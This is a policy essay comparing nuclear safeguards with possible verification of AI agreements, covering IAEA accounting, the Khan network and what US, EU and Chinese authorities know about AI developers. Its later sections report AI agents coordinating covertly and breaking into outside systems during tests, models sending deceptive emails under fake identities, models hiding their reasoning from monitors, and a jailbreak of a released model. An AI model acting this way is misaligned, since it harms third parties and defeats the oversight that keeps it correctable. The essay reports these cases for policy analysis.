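The distinction matters for AI because safeguards are meant to detect a forbidden move from civilian to military use, and the American and Chinese armed forces break no such rule when they buy a commercial AI model. The two countries are also among the five that need not accept safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008) explains that Washington volunteered some civilian plants for inspection in 1967 because other countries feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The United States later listed more than 200 eligible facilities, of which the IAEA had selected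 about 18 since 1981. The IAEA's conclusions for 2024, reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, still covered only "selected facilities" in the five nuclear-weapon states. An AI inspection agency on the same terms would leave out most of what Washington and Beijing want to know about each other.

### From the plant to the IAEA

The standard safeguards agreement, reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), aims at "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in production. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope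 that sustains a chain reaction.

The meaning of "timely" depends on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for nuclear power stations.

The accounts begin at the plant, which the parties divide into material balance areas. The operator measures everything that enters or leaves each area and periodically takes stock. Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35. Its books should show 105 kilograms. If the stocktaking finds 104.6, then 0.4 kilograms is "material unaccounted for":

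material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory.

The national authority collects these records and reports changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. It sends a full balance within 30 days of each stocktaking. IAEA inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and take their own measurements.

A small discrepancy may be only measurement error, but at a big plant even a small percentage error matters. A plant that processed 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. They have to watch for forged records, dummy fuel, and material borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection.

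Private ownership causes little trouble for nuclear safeguards because governments already regulate anyone who handles nuclear material. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) gives this as the reason the standard agreement makes no exceptions for national constitutions or laws. The agreement also protects trade secrets. If one step of a process is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a separate material balance area around it, so that inspectors account for the material entering and leaving without studying the step itself.

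### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), the declared areas they inspected covered little more than a quarter of the site. An inspector interviewed by PNNL, a US national laboratory, recalled heavily escorted visits to only two or three facilities.

Inspectors sent to Iraq under the ceasefire found a secret weapons programme that had employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Davis and Kay judged in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that one uranium separation plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues point out in the first volume of the Brookhaven history (2010) that some of the secret work took place in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting.

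Iraq continued to make dishonest declarations after its defeat. In April 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists, it declared only the nuclear material it had declared before the war and left out much larger amounts. When inspectors later tried to enter the military camps that held the separation equipment, guards stopped them at the front gate while a convoy left at the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and the Iraqis fired warning shots.

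This is the worst case from the earlier calculation about random visits, in which the violating sites are not on the list. The inspectors could have accounted for every gram of material at the declared reactors without learning about the other sites. Baker finds that the early safeguards system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but in every case someone discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon.

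Iraq's government knew what it was failing to declare. A domestic knowledge gap better describes the situation in some of its foreign suppliers' home countries. Inspectors found European technology for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Some of it came from German engineers who had sold designs privately, without Germany's approval.

### The duty to ask about private research

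The IAEA responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that states may add to their safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites and report on activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes. The IAEA can usually go to a declared location at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site. It can also ask to take air, soil or dust samples anywhere in the country to look for traces of secret work. It can follow up questions about whether the new declarations are complete, but it does not routinely check everything in them.

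Research was a problem for the negotiators because a team can develop a centrifuge for a long time without using any uranium. Inspectors then have no material to weigh, and the government may have no licence on file showing that the team exists. Germany, which had a large nuclear industry, told the IAEA's governing board in December 1995 that nuclear activities there were in the hands of "a multitude of individual bodies in industry and science". Most of these activities did not have to be registered or licensed. Japan, which also had a large nuclear industry, added that governments could not usually get research information from private companies or guarantee that it was correct.

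The first draft of the Protocol called for information only "to the extent known to" the state, which would have favoured governments that did not seek it. The final text divides research that uses no nuclear material into two classes, with a weaker duty for private work.

| | Research with a government link, Article 2.a.(i) | Private research, Article 2.b.(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Anyone whom the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or who works on its behalf | Anyone else |
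| What it covers | The whole nuclear fuel cycle | Enrichment, reprocessing, and processing of certain radioactive wastes |
| What the state must do | Report a general description and location | Make "every reasonable effort" to report the same |
| First report due | 180 days after the Protocol takes effect | 180 days after the Protocol takes effect |
| Form for American companies | AP-3, compulsory | AP-4, compulsory |

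Enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, are the two main ways to get material for a bomb. The negotiators kept private research on these in the declaration but left out private work on reactor design, fuel manufacture and uranium conversion, as well as companies' future plans.

The United States and most other speakers at first opposed moving private research into a weaker clause, which required states to make "every reasonable effort". Mexico thought the phrase was imprecise and might create loopholes. Britain wanted it understood that the phrase imposed a serious obligation, and the chairman kept it on that understanding. The IAEA's legal position was that a state could not use its own laws to excuse a failure to comply with the Protocol. A government without the power to question its companies was therefore expected to obtain it.

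The American government took ten years to obtain it. It signed its Additional Protocol in June 1998, Congress passed the necessary law in 2006, and the Commerce Department issued its rules on 31 October 2008. A company doing private enrichment research has to file one of the two forms set out in Bureau of Industry and Security (2017), even if it has never taken government money, and must correct any error within 30 days of finding it. The treaty's "reasonable effort" thus became an ordinary legal requirement for American companies, and it was still in the Bureau of Industry and Security regulations in April 2025. The rules exempt basic scientific research, which would be awkward to copy for AI because one training run can be both an experiment and the making of a product.

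The clause makes it hard for a government to excuse an omission by saying that it never asked. But a declaration that omits a private laboratory can still comply if the government made a proper effort to find it. The government attests that it searched properly, and the IAEA accepts that the search may have missed something. The fifth step of the argument about private developers, by contrast, treats an incomplete declaration as a failure.

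The IAEA cannot tell from an empty declaration whether a government searched carefully and found nothing or hardly looked. It can sometimes find out by other means, because the negotiators rejected a Korean proposal that would have stopped it from relying on public sources and tips when it asked to take samples. If a scientist at an undeclared company publishes a paper on enrichment, the IAEA can ask the government about it, but a private laboratory that publishes nothing is much harder to find.

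How well this would work between the United States and China is uncertain, because neither has accepted the same obligations as countries without nuclear weapons. The United States exempts activities of direct national security significance. China accepted only the measures relevant to its links with countries without nuclear weapons. An American official worried about a secret Chinese AI project would probably want more than an assurance that China had made a reasonable effort to find it.

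### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in building its bomb. Khan and his associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through companies and middlemen in Europe, Africa and Asia.

One of the manufacturers was Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company that made thousands of centrifuge parts for a customer in Dubai. The company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to Italy, where officials found the parts on board. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December.

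Malaysia had not signed an Additional Protocol at the time, but signing one might not have been enough. The Protocol's lists cover equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, but not dual-use items, which also have ordinary industrial uses. A company that believed it was making oil equipment would have had no reason to report it. A law that requires companies to tell their government what they know is little help when middlemen have arranged the business, as they did here, so that the manufacturer does not need to know what it is making.

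It is also unclear how private the network was. Pakistan's government said Khan had acted without its approval, and pardoned him in 2004 after a televised confession. Khan later withdrew the confession and said he had taken the blame for others. If Pakistani officials knew about the sales, the government's claim of ignorance was false. A government accused of breaking an AI agreement could likewise claim that it didn't know what one of its companies was doing, and a rival would find this hard to disprove.

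In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have and enforce laws against private trade of this kind. The resolution gave governments less excuse for not knowing about such trade, but it left enforcement to the same governments that had missed the network.

An AI company training a frontier model is easier for its government to find than Khan's suppliers were, because the company knows what it is making and needs a great deal of equipment. The closer parallels to Khan's middlemen are resellers who buy chips for a hidden customer, or small firms that adapt someone else's model for military use without disclosing it.

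### What an AI account would count

A national accounting system for AI could list developers, large training runs, finished models or the chips used to train them. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since they are physical objects that inspectors can count. Finished models are the least suitable, because nuclear accounting depends on material being in only one place at a time. The theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a store 8 kilograms short, but a developer whose model is copied still has the model, so the equation gives zero material unaccounted for.

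Counting copies would not solve this. A company may run many copies of one model to serve its customers, so the number changes for innocent reasons. A copy gives off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a slight alteration can defeat a simple comparison with the original file. There is also no natural significant quantity, because one copy is enough to make more.

The nuclear timetable also depends on the months it takes to turn most civilian material into a bomb. A stolen AI model can be used without further development, and running it takes far fewer computers than training it did, so an inspector who noticed the theft a month later would probably be too late.

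The Khan network shows how much nuclear safeguards gain from counting material. The network dealt in files as well as machine parts, and Swiss investigators found electronic copies of nuclear weapon designs on its members' computers. Switzerland destroyed its copies, but nobody could be sure how many others existed. The damage was limited because a buyer of the designs still needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which safeguards track. Someone who obtains the file of a dangerous AI model already has most of what they need to use it as a weapon.

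The Protocol's research clauses are therefore a better precedent for AI than its material accounts. A government could require developers to report where they train their largest models, what the models are for and who holds copies, much as American companies report private enrichment research. The government would then know more about its own developers, at modest cost. A rival government could check some of these reports, such as the location of a large data centre, but could not count the copies. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, even the company cannot know who holds it, although its government could still declare the training run that produced it.

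## What Washington and Beijing know about their own AI companies

As of early December 2026, no federal law required American companies to report on their AI models the way they must report on private uranium enrichment research. The federal government still knew quite a lot about the country's frontier developers, but this was mostly information they had agreed to share. Beijing had much wider legal powers over Chinese companies, though it is less clear how much it had learned about their models' capabilities by using those powers.

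### What American companies must report

In an October 2023 order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers tell the Commerce Department when they trained very large models, how the models did in safety tests, and who held the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The reporting rule did not last long enough to show how complete the reports would have been, but Biden did not need a new law from Congress to impose it.

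The states now have the widest reporting rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Unlike any federal agency, the office therefore has a legal right to information about some unreleased models.

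The threshold in the Californian law may exclude more models than the legislature intended. A model that used fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under the law, however capable it is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than that.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been hurt, or a catastrophic risk has materialized. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. California may share these reports with the federal government but does not have to.

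New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. One national rule would presumably suit OpenAI better than fifty state ones. It could also give Washington a legal right to information that companies must already give California.

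### What they volunteer

The US government's main technical contact with the companies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The agreements allow tests in classified facilities, with evaluators from other agencies. By the time it signed them, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

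Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version may refuse to write attack software even though it is able to. With fewer or no refusals, testers can learn what the model is capable of, which a foreign intelligence officer with an ordinary subscription cannot easily find out.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a more ambitious arrangement than CAISI's earlier agreements. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose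 those partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The test also covers only one danger, hacking, so a model that was mediocre at that but very good at planning air strikes might never count as a covered model.

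The 30 days also lead up to a release, which never happens if a company keeps a model for its own use, although the order does let developers ask whether a model still under development is covered. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the process, that officials told companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, not early versions. The same people said that the framework seemed to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

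Outsiders have to rely on such sources because the framework is secret. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the administration finished it by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Leading developers agreed to it at a White House meeting on 4 August, but it was still unpublished in mid-October.

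The government brings its own knowledge to these tests. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists government resources that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If a model gives a detailed answer about nuclear weapon design, its developer may be unable to tell whether the answer is right, and may not be allowed to find out. For dangers of this kind, the government and the developer each lack knowledge that the other has, and joint testing is probably the only way to close the gap.

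### Three weeks with Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, but held it back from wide release because it was so good at hacking. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with cybersecurity safeguards. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had told officials about it. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other models shared it. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both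 models for everyone.

If these accounts are right, American officials had tested the model with its developer's help but learned about the problem from another company. The testers may have seen similar weaknesses and considered them acceptable. But a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there was no interagency review before the order, according to S&P Global (2026), so the people who sent the letter may not have consulted those who tested the model. Different parts of a government can know different things about the same company, just as the Soviet General Staff and Foreign Ministry knew different things about missiles.

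The episode also shows how much power Washington can exert over a company. One letter took a leading American product off the market worldwide within hours. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

However, the order's legal basis was weak. The department had issued it under a 2018 export control law, but according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had said in three published opinions that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada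 sued to overturn the order.

Even if the courts had upheld this power, it would only have let the government restrict a model it already knew about. An export licence controls who may use a product, but does not oblige the company to describe what else it has built.

The threat of such an order may still lead companies to tell officials more. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after showing officials what the model could do. Officials cleared a broad launch on about 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer could regard the review as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank is hostile to the administration, but the timing supports its argument. A company that fears its next launch will be blocked has a strong reason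 to show officials any model it plans to sell, but less reason to mention one it does not.

### What the companies knew first

In early May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using to evaluate an unreleased model struggled to complete their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes gradually became a sort of message board, where the agents shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work. Agents from these tests later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers gave this account at a security conference in August.

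Two other developers had similar incidents. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. In Meta's case, a contractor, Irregular, misconfigured a test and left Muse Spark 1.1 connected to the internet, and the model broke into an outside service and made changes there. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment, though that would have made little difference to the company affected.

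Company staff were in a position to notice all of these incidents first. Outsiders don't know how soon staff told the government, and they may have done so privately well before telling the public. But warnings can also stay inside a company. In September The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A government that asked only the executives would have received a more reassuring answer than one that asked the engineers.

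The British government discovered similar behaviour through its own tests. In July its AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. It attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. Its researchers say they still do not fully understand why the models went beyond the test and acted against real targets.

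The British result is good evidence that a competent government laboratory can make its own discoveries once it has access to a model. Access is harder to get when companies have not released the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. They also said that some of the models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them, or had written misleading reasoning to disguise it.

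The sources are anonymous, and some want their employers to stop training new models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. But there is other evidence that stronger models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

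Staff at both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The American review system depends largely on release, so if the companies withheld their strongest models because they judged them too dangerous to sell, the government could lose its best opportunity to examine them.

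### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that he had just ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

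| Layer | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitors what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and keeps them from hacking other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Checks that the first layer works and that the company fixes the problems found |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board of directors | Receives reports from all the others and makes sure the company acts on them |

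The reports go only to the board. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company could comply fully without telling the government how many unreleased models it has, what the auditor found, or whether a model had recently broken into someone else's computers. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

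The Accord lets the companies meet to set common standards and leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually turn the measures into law. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The second and third layers are the most useful for verification. If the six companies do what they have promised, each will have an internal inspection team and an auditor's report, much as the operators of missile bases had records that someone else could check. A government that later wanted to make a declaration could require a copy of the report instead of inventing a way to collect the information. It would also have to decide what the auditors should count, because an auditor who assesses whether safety controls work may never list the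 models, their copies or where the company keeps them.

### What Brussels can demand

The European Union has passed the kind of law that Washington lacks. Its AI Act requires a developer that wants to sell a general-purpose model in Europe to keep technical documents about it, including how much computing power its training used, and to hand them over on request. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will, and must report serious incidents.

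Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission can therefore legally demand documents about an American model that US officials may have to ask the developer to share voluntarily.

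The Commission has yet to show that its powers work on the incidents of 2026. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web, citing Euronews. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Some lawyers think the investigations will fail, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. If they are right, Europe's law, like the American framework, doesn't cover the strongest models until their developers decide to sell them.

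The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Whatever the Commission learns belongs to the Commission, which is not a party to any talks between Washington and Beijing. The European example mainly shows that a government can require reporting by law without driving the leading developers out of its market.

### Does Beijing see everything?

Americans often assume that the Chinese government knows everything its companies know. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, writes that Beijing has "veto power" over which AI products its citizens can use and what content those products may produce. Chinese law supports this claim. Rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public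 a generative AI service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, the authorities had registered 302 such services. Regulators can also inspect a provider and make it explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

Chinese regulators can block a product without knowing much about its capabilities. The technical standard that companies followed for these assessments from 2024 listed 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", and called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Most of the risks concern what a chatbot might say, such as expressing political dissent, discriminating against people or revealing their secrets. Regulators therefore learn much more from these tests about whether a model will criticise the Communist Party than about whether it could break into a power station's computers.

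The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that kept its strongest model in-house would therefore not have to register it under these rules. The American framework has a similar gap.

Beijing has other ways to get information from its AI companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the intelligence services. No American official has such a broad power to demand cooperation in secret. Chinese companies must also allow the Communist Party to set up branches among their staff. Under a strategy called military–civil fusion, which Xi Jinping has overseen through a central commission since 2017, the state pushes civilian technology into the armed forces and encourages companies to work with them. A Chinese official who wanted to see a particular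 model could almost certainly do so.

Chinese officials have to know what to ask for, and companies do not always volunteer information. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's biggest technology companies, discovered a serious flaw in Log4j, software that runs on a vast number of computers worldwide. Alibaba told the American foundation that maintains Log4j on 24 November. China's industry ministry learned of the flaw from another source on 9 December. It then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, according to the *21st Century Business Herald*, a Chinese newspaper. The flaw could have been used as a powerful cyber weapon, and the government apparently did not know about it for 15 days after Alibaba reported it to the foundation.

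The ride-hailing company Didi hid its violations of data law from regulators for much longer. In 2021, after Didi listed its shares in New York against the authorities' wishes, they sent officials from seven agencies into the company. In July 2022, the Cyberspace Administration fined Didi 8 billion yuan, saying that the violations had begun in June 2015 and that the company had pretended to comply while evading supervision. Other companies must have taken note of the punishment. Still, a regulator with nearly unlimited powers took seven years to establish what a very prominent company had been doing with its data.

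Neither case involved an AI model, and both came before the 2023 rules. Beijing has paid closer attention to AI companies since then. The evidence on China is thinner than the evidence on the United States, partly because a Chinese engineer who worried about an unreleased model would take a far greater risk by talking to a reporter. The absence of Chinese stories like the one Mills tells does not mean that Chinese companies have no such models, or that their government knows about them.

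The two cases suggest that authoritarian governments, like democracies, can have gaps in what they know about their own AI companies. The American gap exists mainly because officials may lack the legal authority to ask. Chinese officials can ask anything, but companies may tell them what they want to hear, and the officials who check may be looking for the wrong thing. Beijing would be better placed than Washington to collect the facts for a declaration once it had decided to make one. But American negotiators might find its assurances harder to believe, because they have fewer independent ways to check them.

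The positions are partly reversed for models already released. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of many of their models, so American officials can download and test them without anyone's permission. When an American model runs only on its developer's computers, Chinese officials have to test it as customers, if the developer lets them.

The table compares the AI-specific duties of developers under each government as they stood in early December 2026.

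| What the government might want to know | US federal government | California | European Commission | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a company is training a very large model | Voluntary | No duty | Notice within two weeks | No general duty |
| What the model can do | Voluntary tests | Public report on release | Documents on request, and its own tests | Security assessment, for public services |
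| That something has gone wrong | Voluntary | Within 15 days, for a narrow class of incidents | Serious incidents | Illegal content in a model's output |
| Risks from models used only internally | Voluntary | Regular summary | Disputed | No duty to register them |

### How far secrecy and compulsion could close the gap

This comparison rests on public documents, but a good part of what governments know about AI companies is secret. The NSA's test is classified, the framework that uses it is unpublished, and CAISI can test models in facilities closed to journalists. The U-2 photographs that disproved the bomber gap were also secret. Even if American officials had a complete list of unreleased models, the public record might look much as it does now.

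Governments can also compel more from AI companies than they currently do. Biden used an old law to obtain reports on training runs, and the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with a letter. Frontier developers are few and well known, so they would be easier to list than the owners of America's thousands of biological laboratories. They are mostly eager to stay on good terms with the government, which is also a customer for their models. Most of what they know is in writing. A company that trains a model at great expense has a record of when it did so and on which computers, and could hand over that record in a day.

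This is a good argument that the gap could be small, but a weaker one that it already is. Even with secret access, a government needs people who can use it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained in June that the government had done no preparatory work and had not hired the experts it needed. He called the resulting system "almost vibes-based", in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. He is a political opponent, but the handling of Fable 5 fits his description. Officials approved it, blocked it and cleared it again within three weeks, and the public explanation for the block was a weakness that another company had found.

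The second difficulty is legal authority. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through private orders to single companies. An analysis of the June order, also in Just Security, argues that the president would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to make the review compulsory. A court could strike down an improvised power at any time. American intelligence agencies cannot easily fill the gap by spying, because the law restricts surveillance of Americans inside the United States. China's agencies face no such restriction when they target an American company, so Beijing could conceivably know some things about a San Francisco laboratory that Washington does not.

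Reporting can also be too slow. The agents at OpenAI began coordinating in early May, a month before Trump signed his order and three months before the framework was ready. Quarterly reports, as in California, would be fast enough for a list of training runs but too slow for a model that was breaking into other computers. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports were insufficient. It called for compulsory reporting, power to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use their own models. Bills in Congress, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would address parts of this. The FRONTIER Act would make a civilian agency responsible for federal oversight.

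How much these shortcomings matter depends on what a treaty would require. If each government had to list the largest training runs in its territory, Washington could probably comply within months of passing a short law, and Beijing could probably do so sooner. But neither government could honestly certify that no company had a model capable of crippling a power grid. Better reporting would help only to the extent that the companies understand their own models.

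A government also needs permission to share what it knows. The June order promises developers that confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements will cover their models, which was sensible if the aim was to get companies to volunteer them. But an official who learns of a model on those terms may not be allowed to tell a foreign government about it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the unpublished framework prevents the United States from sharing models with other governments at all. An AI agreement could settle this with rules on trade secrets like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

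## Commercial AI models in weapons: what could be declared and checked

A government with a complete list of its companies' AI models would still have to work out which ones its armed forces were using, and for what. Armed forces often get a commercial model as part of a larger product, after a cloud company and a defence contractor have both handled it. An agreement would have to define and count the models in their final military form (step 1 of the argument about private developers), which is much harder than defining and counting missiles.

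### From the developer to the drone

Defence contractors already sell software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and suggests how soldiers could attack a target. Fujimoto and Benz expect frontier models to become part of these tools and point to three partnerships from 2024.

In the loosest of these arrangements, the arms maker Lockheed Martin used Meta's Llama for jobs such as writing code and analysing data. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reported that Meta had just opened Llama to American military and intelligence agencies. Because Llama is an open-weight model, Lockheed could run it on its own computers without Meta learning what else it was used for. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, arranged to use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud for classified work. The partnership between OpenAI and Anduril, which makes drones and other arms, brought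 the developer closest to a weapon. The two companies agreed to work on defences against hostile drones, using Anduril's data to train the models.

Suppose an army buys drone-tasking software from a contractor. The software is built on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps secret. The developer trains the model and tests it on general tasks. A cloud company installs it on a classified network. The contractor connects it to tools such as maps, camera feeds and the drones' controls, and writes the prompts, which are standing instructions for the model. The contractor may also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on military images or reports. When an officer asks for a search of a valley, the model proposes which drones should go where.

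Each participant ends up with part of the information about the system. A likely division is:

| | Developer | Cloud company and contractor | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Has the original | Run a copy | Gets the model's answers, usually without the file |
| Training data | Knows the general data | Know any military data they add | Knows the data it supplied |
| Test results | Has its general tests | Have tests of the whole product | Gets briefings and can run its own trials |
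| Prompts and tools | May help to set them up | Write and maintain them | Can ask for them under the contract |
| Usage logs | May see none | May see some | Can obtain them |

Some of the best public evidence for this division comes from a lawsuit over Anthropic's models. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model.

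The Pentagon also has incomplete knowledge of the commercial models it buys. An Anthropic official said in 2025 that the company does not share its weights, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop that a government with the raw weights could do "a lot more" than one with access to the model alone. The Pentagon would not say how it had vetted the models it was buying.

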